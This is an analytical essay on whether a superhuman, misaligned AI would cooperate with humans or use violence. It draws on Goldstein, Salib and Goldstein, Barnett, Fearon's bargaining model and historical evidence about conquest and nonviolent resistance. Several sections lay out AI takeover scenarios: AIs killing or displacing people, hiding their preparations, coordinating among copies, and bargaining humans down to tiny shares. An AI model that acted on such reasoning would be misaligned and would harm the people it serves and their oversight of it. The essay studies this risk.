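# Whether cooperation will outperform violence once AI greatly exceeds human capabilities

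## The question and the argument in outline

An AI far more capable than any human could get what it wanted from people by making deals with them or by forcing them. Legal scholars, economists, philosophers and AI safety researchers disagree about which it would have reason to choose. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein starts from the observation that most conflicts do not end in war, because war causes both sides losses that a settlement would avoid. He then argues that the usual causes of peace may be missing between humans and AIs. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, base a legal proposal on the same observation. They argue that if AIs could make contracts, own property and sue, humans and AIs with quite different goals would both gain more from years of trade than from trying to destroy each other.

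Critics reply that trade beats war only while the weaker party is useful or dangerous. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s. He argues that the economics of trade doesn't imply Europeans would have grown richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because the Native Americans' labor may have been worth no more than the land. Someone can accept this and still think that trade has served humanity well. The open question is whether the conditions that made trade worthwhile would survive a very large gap in ability.

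### Cooperation, violence and four outcomes

Cooperation here means dealings that each party prefers to being left alone by the other, such as trade, contracts and shared rule-making. Violence means getting one's way by force or the threat of it, and includes seizure, forced labour, disempowerment and killing. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint prefers that to being shot but would rather have been left alone, so the robbery counts as violence even if nobody fires. War is narrower than violence. Goldstein takes it to be large-scale, violent, sustained conflict in pursuit of some goal, so an AI that seized everything it wanted in an afternoon would have used violence without fighting a war.

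Talk of "peace" with AI tends to run together outcomes that would be very different to live under.

| Outcome | What humans keep | What holds the AI to it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade under enforceable rights | Their property, and the freedom to refuse an offer | Courts, and the value of further deals |
| Settlement under threat | A share worth no more than a fight would cost the AI | The cost of that fight |
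| Lasting extraction | Enough to go on producing | The output it takes from living people |
| Removal of humans | Nothing that they control, and perhaps not their lives | Nothing |

Only trade under enforceable rights is cooperation in the sense just given, but settlement and extraction can also look peaceful for a long time. Salib and Goldstein describe the reverse case, in which humans exploit AIs that have little more than a right not to be deleted. An AI gets 1,500 units of whatever it values if it obeys and 1,000 if it rebels, so it obeys, even though it would have had 3,000 if the humans had ignored it. A forecast that superhuman AI will not go to war with humanity is therefore compatible with humans ending up in that AI's position.

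Trade under rights also depends on the stronger side leaving the courts in place. A court can enforce a contract for a vaccine but not an AI's promise never to overthrow humanity because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, a breach would leave no court to sue in and perhaps nobody to bring the claim. Much of the dispute is about what, other than a contract, could make the stronger side preserve the courts.

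### Two senses of "outperform"

The claim that cooperation outperforms violence could mean two things. Cooperation might benefit the agent that chooses it, as when an AI compares trade with seizure and finds that trade gets it more of what it wants. Or institutions that practise cooperation might spread and replace those that don't. Trading states grow richer than raiding ones, attract migrants, and pay for better armies, and other states copy them.

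A raid may enrich the raiders even in a century when raiding peoples as a whole are declining, and that decline doesn't make the raid a bad choice for them. Cooperative institutions also need rivals and time to spread. Their historical success came from contests among many competitors over many generations, so it is weak evidence about a single decision by an AI whose victory would leave no competitor to outgrow it. The historical record would be more relevant if many AIs kept competing with one another. Even then, it would suggest only that cooperation favours those who can contribute to the joint enterprise, which may or may not include people.

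### How capable, and with what goals

Superhuman AI means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every task, including strategy, science and engineering. Misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and the public do not want. Those goals need not be hostile. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover as many prime numbers as it can. That goal would still conflict with people's, because electricity used to light a town can't also be used to find primes. Salib and Goldstein also remark that a buyer and a seller are misaligned in the same way, since each pursues its own interests, but that contracts still let them do business. Much of the hopeful case depends on this comparison. If it carries over to AIs, humans could live safely beside an AI without first solving the hard technical problem of giving it human values.

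Salib and Goldstein sort AIs by power. Humans can reliably control a low-power AI, however badly its interests conflict with theirs. Their example is GPT-4, which its owner could switch off at once. A moderate-power AI, whose abilities are roughly human but could be well above or below, has some chance of escaping or ending human control but also risks losing a fight. A high-power AI would reliably win one. Their legal proposal is meant for moderate-power AIs. They concede that cooperation with humans is impossible at the limit of AI power, because such an AI could attack while losing almost nothing and would have no use for human work. Goldstein makes a similar exception in his own paper, where he says that strategic models of conflict do not apply to a person treading on an ant-hill.

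Salib and Goldstein think an AI could become very powerful without reaching that limit, and so still prefer trade. They add that even a superintelligent AI need not count as high-power, since humans might stay valuable to it. This blurs their category by combining whether an AI would win a fight with whether it would gain by winning. An AI that was certain to win could still lose a good workforce by fighting.

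### The game theory

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Salib and Goldstein illustrate it with a sale that no court will enforce. The buyer's gain comes first in each cell.

| | Seller delivers | Seller keeps the goods |
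|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer keeps the money | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the seller delivers, the buyer gets 5 by cheating and 3 by paying. If the seller keeps the goods, the buyer gets 1 by cheating and 0 by paying. The buyer does better by cheating either way. The same is true for the seller, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Now suppose a court enforces the deal, and damages and legal costs leave each party with 2 when only one cheats. Each then does better by being honest, whatever the other does.

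Repeated dealings can partly replace a court in enforcing agreements. Suppose the same two traders meet every month, and each refuses all further business with a partner who has cheated once. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to a gain one period later relative to the same gain now. Trading honestly forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later month, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is therefore worth more whenever δ is above one half. At δ = 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14. At δ = 0.25, honesty is worth 4 and cheating about 5.3, so the trader cheats.

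This works only if the future is open-ended. If both know which month is the last, neither has a reason to behave in that month, which removes the reason to behave in the month before, and so on back to the start. The victim must also still be around to refuse to trade again, because a thief who kills the shopkeeper and keeps the shop does not drop back to an income of 1. Salib and Goldstein's case for peace rests on a repeated game of this kind, in which an attack ends the game.

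### The premises and their denials

Put together, the hopeful argument has seven premises, and critics deny all of them.

1. Cooperation has usually won. In the long run, societies that relied on trade, law and consent have outdone those that relied on conquest and coercion. Critics point to long and profitable stretches of conquest and slavery, and say that cooperation did best where the parties were of comparable strength.

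2. It won partly because fighting was costly. Even a likely winner stood to lose soldiers and cities, and might lose the war, so it had something to gain by settling. The denial is that these costs shrink as the gap in power widens. An AI whose weapons killed people quickly and left the factories intact would give up very little by attacking.

3. People's willing work was valuable. Workers who choose their jobs bring skill and care that an overseer cannot easily extract, and dead workers bring nothing. Economists add that a party better at every task can still gain by trading with a weaker one, because its own time or equipment is worth more elsewhere; they call this comparative advantage. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* answers that the theory predicts mutual gains only under certain conditions, which a superintelligence would probably not meet. A reader's comment there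 goes further: if people did produce something worth having, an AI able to take whatever it liked could probably make them produce it.

4. Future dealings were worth more than a seizure. People who lose everything to a thief have nothing left to sell him next year. Critics say that an AI could put machines where people had been and go on earning, so that seizure would cost it much less of the future than it cost a human conqueror.

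5. Everyone needed common institutions. A strong party that breaks the law to rob a weak one damages the rules that protect its own property, and warns its other partners. The critics' answer is that AIs could keep laws among themselves that leave humans out, much as human law enforces contracts between farmers and slaughterhouses without protecting the pigs' lives.

6. Power rested on many people. Rulers needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and had to keep enough of them content. Here the denial applies to human rulers as much as to AIs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, warns in an interview summarised under the title *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that people stand to lose political power along with their jobs, since a government has less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed".

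7. These conditions will still hold once AI greatly exceeds human capabilities. Critics think that a single development would undo several of them together. Machines that do what people do, better and more cheaply, replace the worker, the soldier and the taxpayer at once.

Each of the five conditions in the middle of the list supports the hopeful side separately, so it does not need all of them, but they support different outcomes. If an AI would still lose a lot by fighting humans and no other condition holds, humans can expect a settlement under threat, on terms that worsen as those losses shrink. If human work stays valuable but people cannot defend themselves, an AI is as likely to force them to work as to trade with them, unless they work much better by consent. For trade under enforceable rights, the AI must either gain more from free people than from captive ones or need a legal order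 that it cannot keep for itself while denying it to humans.

### Cooperation among AIs

The argument also leaves open who cooperates with whom. Soldiers in an army cooperate to fight others, and the merchants, insurers and captains of the Atlantic slave trade cooperated by contract to buy and sell enslaved people. Goldstein suggests that AIs might organise themselves first by striking at companies that employ AI workers, pooling money through digital currencies, settling joint policy by online polls and punishing defectors with cyberattacks. Later they might pay for police forces and levy taxes. In the hopeful argument, institutions much like these keep the peace among humans, but in Goldstein's account they could allow AIs to rival a human state.

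Copies of a single system might need even less organisation. Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that copies with identical goals, if they could coordinate, would act as one decision-maker. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs contract and property rights but no right to reproduce. Contract and property rights are meant to give AIs incentives to keep peace with humans, and an AI that could easily coordinate with a great many copies of itself might no longer have those incentives.

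## Whether cooperative institutions have beaten violent ones in history

The first premise of the hopeful argument is that cooperation has usually won in the long run. Salib and Goldstein treat this as familiar from human affairs. They say that trade creates immense value over time and violence destroys it. Most of today's rich countries do have courts that protect property. But it is harder to show that the courts made them rich, and harder still to show that the people who used force in the past would have gained more by leaving others alone.

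### Institutions and income in former colonies

The standard illustration is Korea, where the South, with private property and markets, grew rich while the North stagnated under central planning. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) mentions such pairs but argues that they do not settle much. Rich countries can afford better courts, so wealth may produce good institutions, or a third factor, such as culture, may produce both.

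To get round this, they needed an instrument, which is a variable that shaped institutions long ago but doesn't affect income today in any other way. They chose European death rates in the colonies. Many Europeans settled in colonies where they could survive, and they wanted the rights they had known at home. In Australia, where most early settlers were former convicts, settlers demanded jury trials, freedom from arbitrary arrest and elected representatives. Few Europeans settled where they died quickly, and there the colonial power tended to set up what the researchers call an extractive state, whose main purpose was to move the colony's wealth to the coloniser. Their extreme example is the Belgian Congo. The researchers argue that both kinds of institution outlived colonial rule.

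Europeans knew about the death rates and acted on them. In the Sierra Leone Company's first year, 72% of its European settlers died. A British committee looking for somewhere to send convicts rejected an island in the Gambia River because it thought the death rate there was too high even for them.

Acemoglu and colleagues ran their main test on 64 former colonies, using death rates for soldiers, sailors and bishops between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. They measured present institutions with an index of how safe investors are from having their property seized. Those death rates alone accounted for over a quarter of the variation in the index. The resulting estimate implies that giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's could raise Nigerian incomes as much as sevenfold in the long run. In the working-paper version, they attributed about three-quarters of the income differences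 among former colonies to institutions.

Mendez (2026), in *Do Institutions Cause Prosperity?*, reran the calculation. With the instrument, one more point on the ten-point index raises the logarithm of income per head by 0.944, which makes income about 2.6 times as high. The plain correlation, without the instrument, gives 0.522, or about 1.7 times. The instrument increases the estimate even though it is meant to remove the effect of wealth on institutions, which would be expected to reduce it. The usual explanation is that the index measures institutions only roughly, which weakens the plain correlation. Settler deaths may also be connected with present income by some route other than institutions, which would make the larger figure wrong.

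The diseases that killed European settlers might still be making local people sick and poor. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that malaria and yellow fever, the main killers of Europeans, had much less effect on local adults, who had acquired immunity. Local troops in Bengal and Madras died at 11 and 13 per thousand a year, slightly below the rate for British troops in Britain, while British troops stationed there died at between 70 and 170 per thousand.

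The most damaging criticism concerns the death rates. The economist David Albouy objected that some of the highest figures were implausible, that many countries without their own figure were assigned a neighbour's, and that some rates came from soldiers on campaign and others from soldiers in barracks. The Latin American figures were based on deaths among bishops, scaled up to match those of soldiers. When Albouy dropped the observations he thought unreliable, which left 28 countries, and added a control for campaigns, the link between mortality and institutions nearly vanished. With an instrument that weak, the estimated effect of institutions on income can take almost any value.

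Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, agreed that the extreme death rates were a problem and capped them at 250 per thousand. They say that with the cap, their result holds even in the 28 countries Albouy kept. They call his removal of almost 60% of the sample arbitrary, and they trace much of his result to Gambia, whose institutions the index rates more highly than its recent history would suggest. But if one country can change the result, the sample is too small to support an exact figure, whichever side is right about the bishops. Buchner, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Scientific Consensus*, surveyed 352 experts on the dispute and still describe it as unsettled. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson have not conceded, and Johnson (2025) returned to European mortality in *The Institutional Origins of Shared Prosperity*, a revised version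 of his Nobel lecture.

If the original estimate is roughly right, it supports the claim that institutions protecting property make a country richer. It doesn't show that conquerors lose by extraction, because it measures the present income of the people living in a place, not what the extractors gained. King Leopold II of Belgium, for example, ran the Congo as a private possession until 1908 and forced its people to gather rubber. What he gained did not depend on Congolese incomes a century later.

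Both kinds of colony also began with conquest. The best performers include the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, where settlers had secure property rights to land that their governments had largely taken from other people. Average income in those countries today mostly reflects the incomes of the settlers' descendants and later immigrants. The peoples who lost the land are now small minorities, so their incomes have little effect on the average, which also leaves out the peoples who died out.

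### Unarmed campaigns against armed governments

Revolts allow a more direct comparison of methods. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which sought to bring down a regime, end an occupation or win self-rule. It classed each campaign as mainly nonviolent or mainly violent, and counted it as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had visibly contributed to the result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count to 2019 with a slightly stricter time limit, and found similar success rates among the 565 campaigns that had ended.

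| Outcome of campaigns, 1900–2019 | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

The explanation starts with a government's dependence on its officials and soldiers, who can refuse to work or to shoot protesters. Many more people will join a strike than a guerrilla band, and a large and varied crowd is more likely to include the relatives, customers and neighbours of those who keep the regime going. In Serbia in 2000, the security forces disobeyed orders to fire on demonstrators. In South Africa, many white business owners publicly supported the movement against apartheid after waves of strikes, boycotts and sanctions.

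Among campaigns that met with violent repression, Stephan and Chenoweth found that large-scale defection by the security forces more than quadrupled the chances of success. Their evidence that nonviolence causes those defections is weaker. Defections occurred in 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones, but the connection was not statistically significant in a regression. They also expected repression to backfire and help nonviolent campaigns, but found no such effect.

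These campaigns rely on coercion, so they aren't cooperation in the way that trade is. A general strike is supposed to hurt, and Stephan and Chenoweth stress that nonviolent resisters win concessions against their opponent's will. The comparison can test whether people without weapons can get their way against people who have them. This bears on the hopeful argument because humans facing a stronger AI might have to rely on the same methods.

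Counts of past campaigns may overstate how often nonviolence succeeds, because they can miss its failures. A failed guerrilla war leaves thousands dead and is recorded in databases of wars, while a failed protest movement may lead to only a few arrests that no foreign newspaper reports. Stephan and Chenoweth called this the major limitation of their study and asked specialists to point out failures they had missed. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, cites a later search of South America that found 13 missing campaigns. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded, a rate of 27%, about the same as for violent campaigns.

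Dworschak then reran the eight statistical models in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book. The three that used all 323 campaigns showed a clear advantage for nonviolence. In the most demanding model, which used 134 campaigns and the full set of controls, the estimated effect of nonviolence was 0.43 with a standard error of 0.68. In terms of odds, this is consistent with anything from nonviolence cutting the odds of success by more than half to raising them nearly sixfold. Chenoweth and Stephan had marked this result as highly significant because nonviolence and the number of participants were significant when tested together. In Dworschak's simulations, adding one failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main findings.

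In the book's defense, if nonviolence works by drawing large crowds, then a model that holds crowd size constant removes part of the effect it is supposed to measure. But crowds may also be large because a government is already hated and weak, and then crowd size would explain both the choice of method and the outcome. In the preprint *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) are more critical than Dworschak. They argue that the book misreported some results and that modest changes to the models undo others. They find no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, but they also report no evidence that nonviolence backfires.

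A single extra case could not close a gap of 25 percentage points in the raw counts, but it can remove confidence that the method, rather than the circumstances in which people chose it, produced the gap. Wider counts lower the nonviolent success rate slightly but do not reverse the result. *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), which adds overlooked campaigns and goes back to 1800, puts the rate at 48%. So it seems safe to say that unarmed movements have often beaten armed governments and that taking up arms has usually failed. It is much less certain that nonviolence doubles a given movement's chances.

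The success rate of nonviolent revolutions has also fallen, from 65% in the 1990s to under 34% since 2010, according to Chenoweth. The rate for violent ones has fallen to 8%. In a later article, Chenoweth reports the lowest nonviolent success rates in more than a century. The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs at Harvard, says that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010, though that category is narrower than nonviolent campaigns as a whole.

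Chenoweth's 2020 essay attributes the decline in unarmed resistance's success mainly to the movements themselves. Their average peak size fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010, and they relied too much on street demonstrations when strikes would have hurt more. But governments have also learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence before the movements have built broad support. If human rulers could cut the success rate of unarmed resistance by about half in two decades, the earlier rate is a poor guide to its chances against a cleverer opponent.

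The success of resistance also seems to depend on ties between the two sides. Stephan and Chenoweth note that differences of culture, religion and language may reduce a movement's leverage over its opponent. *Resistance Is Not Futile* (2026), a study of ethnic minorities, finds that campaigns made up only of politically excluded groups succeed less often than those made up only of privileged ones, although the minorities still did better with nonviolent methods than with violent ones. Soldiers may refuse to shoot at a crowd because they have relatives in it, but an opponent with no human soldiers would not face such refusals.

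### Trade, democracy and war

Salib and Goldstein also suggest that the gains from commerce may explain why economically interdependent countries are less likely to go to war than isolated ones, and why countries that respect the economic rights of marginalised minorities tend to have less strife at home. Both are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A government that expects a war has good reason to stop depending on the enemy's factories, and merchants avoid ports that they expect a navy to blockade. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were among each other's largest trading partners.

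Where trade does keep the peace, it does so because neither government can bomb its trading partner and keep receiving its goods. That restraint weakens if the stronger state could seize its neighbour's mines and work them with its own people.

Democracies have won most of the major wars they have fought in the last two centuries, and people sometimes cite this as proof that governing by consent is stronger than governing by force. Some of these wins may be due to elected leaders avoiding wars they might lose, because they expect a defeat to remove them from office. Soldiers who believe in their government may also fight better, and citizens who trust it may lend it more money. To the extent that they do, consent has made violence more effective, and the people on the losing side were not among those who consented.

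### Where coercion paid

Conquest and forced labour have sometimes been profitable and sometimes not, depending partly on what the conqueror wanted. On the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, the Dutch East India Company wanted nutmeg, which in the early seventeenth century grew almost nowhere else. The islanders kept selling it to the Company's rivals, in breach of agreements that the Company had pressed on them. In 1621 the Company invaded and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the population. It had little need for the islanders' goodwill because other people could tend the trees. It divided the groves among Dutch planters, brought in enslaved workers from elsewhere, and profited from the nutmeg trade for well over a century.

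In the 1830s, cotton planters and gold prospectors in Georgia wanted land that belonged to the Cherokee, many of whom were farmers. The United States government expelled the Cherokee, and planters used enslaved people to farm much of the land. The Cherokee were already trading, but the land was worth more than the trade to the people who took it.

Minerals made coercion attractive for the same reason. At Potosí, in present-day Bolivia, the Spanish found a mountain of silver and compelled villages across the Andes to send men to mine it. The work was terrible and the supervision crude, but the mine still produced enough silver to help pay for Spanish armies for generations. Optimists about cooperation often cite Spain's later decline, when the crown repeatedly defaulted on its debts and the country fell behind its trading rivals. But that decline took more than a century, and the kings who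 spent the silver had little reason to regret using forced labour to get it.

Slavery in the United States is the clearest example of coercion that enriched many of those who practised it but was still defeated in the end. In the 1850s buyers paid rising prices for enslaved people, which they would hardly have done if slave labour lost money. By 1860 cotton, most of it grown by enslaved workers, made up over half of American exports by value. The free states meanwhile had most of the country's factories and railways and drew most of its immigrants, but it took their military victory in the Civil War to end slavery.

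Force was less effective, though, for work that was hard to monitor. An overseer can see whether someone has picked a field of cotton, but it is much harder to tell whether a carpenter is working as well as he could. Some owners in southern towns therefore let skilled enslaved craftsmen find their own customers and keep part of what they earned. The craftsmen remained enslaved and exploited, but this concession shows that willing work was worth something even to people who had every legal power to compel it.

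Germany benefited from conquering modern economies full of skilled workers during the Second World War. France paid it occupation charges far above the cost of the garrison, and Czech arms factories produced for the German army. Most people went to work because they had families to feed. The larger war ruined Germany because the remaining powers combined to defeat it. The occupation would have been much more profitable if there had been nobody left to fight.

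These cases support a narrower premise than the hopeful argument usually starts with. Coercion worked best where wealth was in the ground or work was simple enough to supervise, while cooperation was more successful when people's skill and initiative produced most of the value. Over longer periods, the success of force depended heavily on whether anyone else could punish those who used it.

### Cooperation as a source of violence

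Many of the institutions cited in the hopeful argument grew up to serve war. In 1694 investors founded the Bank of England by lending £1.2 million to a government that needed money to fight France. They lent because Parliament backed the debt and they expected to be repaid. Over the next century Britain could borrow more cheaply than the French crown, so it could keep larger fleets at sea than would be expected for a country of its population. Rulers across Europe built up tax offices, censuses and permanent officials largely to pay for armies. Citizens later used some of the same systems for schools and pensions.

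The Dutch East India Company also depended on cooperation. Strangers in Amsterdam pooled their savings in it, traded its shares and trusted its bookkeeping, and their money bought the ships that went to Banda. Two centuries of European expansion relied on similar arrangements, as did the settler colonies, whose settlers upheld the law among themselves while dispossessing the people around them.

Conquerors often needed partners outside their own society too. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards, too few to take the Aztec capital alone. Most of the soldiers who besieged it in 1521 were Tlaxcalans and other local peoples with their own reasons to hate the Aztecs.

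The long-run success of cooperative societies therefore consisted partly of violence against outsiders, and whether a people gained from it depended on whether they belonged to those societies. That success doesn't show whether AIs that cooperate well with one another would treat humans as insiders.

### Why the record says little about a much wider gap

Every contest in this record was between humans. The Spanish had steel and horses that the Aztecs lacked, but they had no greater innate intelligence. The stronger side's advantages were in equipment, organisation and immunity to disease, all of which the weaker side could sometimes acquire. Māori in New Zealand bought muskets within a few decades of meeting Europeans and designed fortifications that held off British artillery. Ethiopia armed itself with European rifles and destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Formerly enslaved people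 in Haiti defeated the troops that Napoleon sent to restore slavery. The possibility of such defeats was one reason strong powers often settled for treaties. It depended on both sides having roughly equal abilities, which by definition would not be true of humans and superhuman AI.

The colonial death rates suggest that peace can end when an obstacle to conquest disappears. For centuries Europeans held little of tropical Africa beyond coastal forts, partly because African states were strong enough to keep them there and partly because tropical diseases killed them. After 1850 European armies learned to manage these diseases, and Acemoglu and colleagues describe dramatic falls in the armies' death rates. By 1914 European governments ruled nearly the whole continent. Steamships, better guns and rivalry among the European powers also drove the conquest, so the fall in deaths was at most one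 cause among several. Still, whatever peace the diseases had helped to keep did not last once they killed fewer invaders, even though Europeans had by then traded with the coast for four hundred years.

A statistical pattern is also reliable only within the range of cases behind it. In the colonial study, both colonisers and colonised were human, and in the studies of resistance, every government had human soldiers and officials. A regression on such data can show how results change when a regime is more democratic or a movement is larger, but it can't estimate what happens under a ruler that could do without people, because the data include no such ruler. The most unequal encounters are also the most likely to be missing. The colonial study uses present-day income per head, so it leaves out peoples that a stronger neighbour wiped out. The studies of resistance count campaigns, so they leave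 out protests that the police broke up in a morning.

Unequal encounters did not always end badly for the weaker side. In 1833, when many of its sugar plantations still made money, Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire and paid slave owners £20 million in compensation. Enslaved people's revolts, above all the Jamaican rising of 1831, had made slavery look dangerous to keep. But the British government had enough troops to keep suppressing revolts, and it acted partly because many British voters, churchgoers and campaigners had come to think slavery wrong. Restraint of this kind can protect people who are neither strong nor useful, but it requires the stronger side to care what happens to them, and a misaligned AI might not.

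## Whether fighting would still be costly for a much stronger AI

The second premise of the hopeful argument is that fighting harms even the likely winner. An AI that fought humans might lose factories and computers, and might lose the war. Political scientists have a simple model of how the prospect of such losses affects the peace terms the weaker side can get.

### What the cost of a war is worth to the weaker side

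In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why wars happen at all. War destroys things, so both sides would do better to agree on the likely result without fighting. Suppose two people are dividing $100, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. The fight is worth $30 on average to each of them, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

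To apply this to an AI and humans, let p be the probability that the AI wins a war and d the share of the disputed resources that the war destroys. The AI can expect p(1 − d) from fighting, and humans can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Humans will therefore accept any share above (1 − p)(1 − d). The AI will concede up to 1 − p(1 − d), since conceding more would leave it with less than it expects from a war. Both sides prefer any division between these two limits to fighting, and the width of this bargaining range is d for any value of p.

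Salib and Goldstein consider a war that each side is equally likely to win and that destroys 20% of everything. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so a peace could leave humans with anything from 40% to 60%. The other rows below apply the same formulas to a stronger AI.

| AI's chance of winning (p) | Share destroyed (d) | Least humans would accept | Most the AI would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
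| 0.5 | 0.2 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.8% | 20.8% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | about 0.1% | about 0.2% |

In every row there is a deal that both sides prefer to war, as there must be whenever war destroys anything. But if the dispute in the last row were over the world's land, the best deal humans could get would leave about eight billion people with an area slightly smaller than Italy.

Humans might not get even that, because the formulas set only the limits of the range. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes a version in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. That side offers the other only what the other would expect to get from a war, and keeps everything that peace saves. In the middle row, an AI that could make such an offer would leave humans with 0.8%, although it would have conceded 20.8% if pressed. A superhuman negotiator would probably keep the human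 share near the lower figure.

The costs of war also depend on the AI's goals, because Fearon measures them against what a side stands to gain by winning. An AI that wanted very little from Earth might not think even a small war worthwhile. An AI that dislikes risk would also accept a wider range of settlements to avoid war. Suppose the value it puts on resources grows only with their square root, so that each extra unit matters less to it than the one before. With a 99% chance of winning a war that destroys nothing, it would give up almost 2% of the resources to avoid the risk of ending with nothing. This effect would mostly disappear for an AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible, since it might value its last computer nearly as much as its first, and it disappears altogether for an AI that is certain to win.

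### Winning and winning cheaply

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead in technology and other resources that would let its holder dominate the world completely. In the bargaining model, an AI with such an advantage has a p close to 1, but its d could still be high. A country with nuclear weapons might be certain to defeat a neighbour that had none, but gain only radioactive ground. So violence would clearly be better for an AI than a deal only if it had both a decisive strategic advantage and a low d.

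Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI could win with little loss to itself only if its weapons cost almost nothing to make and did great harm to people without damaging anything the AI wanted. The weapons would also have to work so fast that the losing side had no time to destroy things out of spite. Salib and Goldstein think only an extremely powerful AI could meet all these conditions.

The losses that fighting usually brings are less likely to deter an AI that is far better than any human at science, engineering and strategy, because those are the skills needed to find a way to win with few losses. Killing can also leave property intact. The epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas, mostly unintentionally, emptied towns but left the land and its minerals for whoever came next. An AI that killed people while they still ran the power stations would lose its electricity, but that loss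 would shrink as machines took over the work.

Some readers of the post in which Goldstein introduced *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* doubted that the model applies at all. One compared an AI catastrophe to a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. This may be right about an AI that pursues its goal without considering how people will respond. An AI that was superhuman at strategy would understand an offer, but it might find that humans had nothing to offer that it couldn't take. Another reader accepted much of Goldstein's reasoning but denied that human-level ability covers a wide range. If AI passes through that range in a year or two, humans will have little time to bargain from a good position.

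### Whether a compromise would be worth having

Matthew Barnett, of the AI company Mechanize, thinks a misaligned AI is more likely to compromise with humans than to attack them. Goldstein says an online exchange between Barnett and the writer Wei Dai partly inspired his paper.

Barnett argues that takeovers are risky. If one failed, the AI might be destroyed or punished. Even planning one is dangerous, because someone might expose the plan, and every ally the AI recruits makes exposure more likely. Meanwhile, a very capable AI could earn a lot through legal work and buy what it wanted. Barnett concludes that an AI might expect to gain more from compromise even if it could take over the world. He considers it highly likely that humans will at some point trade with AIs whose values differ from theirs. If AI brings changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution this century, he puts the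 chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5%.

Most of these risks depend on someone being able to catch or punish the AI, so they lower p and raise the expected losses from an attack for AIs of roughly human ability. They would matter much less to an AI that could hide its preparations from every human and survive discovery. Barnett's overall estimate of 5% also includes AIs whose values are quite close to people's, so the risk from an AI indifferent to people would presumably be higher.

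One critic accepts Barnett's view that the AI would negotiate, but argues that humans could bargain for no more than the AI would lose by exterminating them. Barnett has suggested that humans might still be well off with a share as small as 0.01%. But 0.01% of the world's land is about 15,000 square kilometres. At Bangladesh's population density, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, humanity would need about 4% of the land, and farms now cover about a third of it.

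Barnett's figure is easier to defend if AI makes the economy vastly larger. Humans with 0.01% of an economy 100,000 times the size of today's would be ten times as rich as they are now. The critic replies that an AI that wants to spread through space has the most use for resources at the start, when it is building the power plants and factories that later growth depends on. Leaving farmland and clean air to humans would set it back most in those early years, when humans would still need to eat.

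The economist Garett Jones has offered some evidence for optimism. Enormous differences in power already exist, yet the powerful mostly trade with the weak when they could destroy them and take what they have. The usual reply is that conquest today ruins a country's most valuable asset, its people. The United States could probably defeat Mexico, but occupying it would be very hard and would destroy much of what Mexicans produce, and the United States would lose a major trading partner. The land, buildings and oil wouldn't be worth that trouble. That would change if machines could do human work more cheaply. People would then live mainly on income from property, which is much easier to steal than labour. A conqueror could get rid of the population, put its own machines to work and continue trading with the territory.

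Jones's observation shows that a wide gap in power isn't enough to cause violence. But it comes from a world where production still depends heavily on people's work and a conqueror has to worry about other armed states. The stronger side used force instead of settling for trade on the Banda Islands and in Cherokee country, where the land or the trees were worth more than the inhabitants' goodwill.

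### Deals that both sides want and cannot make

The model so far rests on the assumption that the two sides will find a deal if one exists. Fearon argues that rational parties can fail to reach one for essentially two reasons. They may have private information that they have an incentive to hide or misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. Barnett sees no good reason to expect either problem between humans and AI, while Goldstein expects both to be unusually severe.

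Suppose an AI knows that it would win a war against humans 99% of the time, while humans believe the odds are even, and that the war would destroy 20% of everything. Humans would then refuse any deal that gave them less than 40% of the total, and the AI would refuse to concede more than 20.8%, so they would fight a war that humans would almost certainly lose. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such mistakes. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into its chance of winning a war, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from. Human generals could also be unfamiliar with an AI's strengths and weaknesses. Biological weapons, for example, might not harm it. Many people may also keep thinking of AIs as obedient tools and never consider that they might have to bargain with one.

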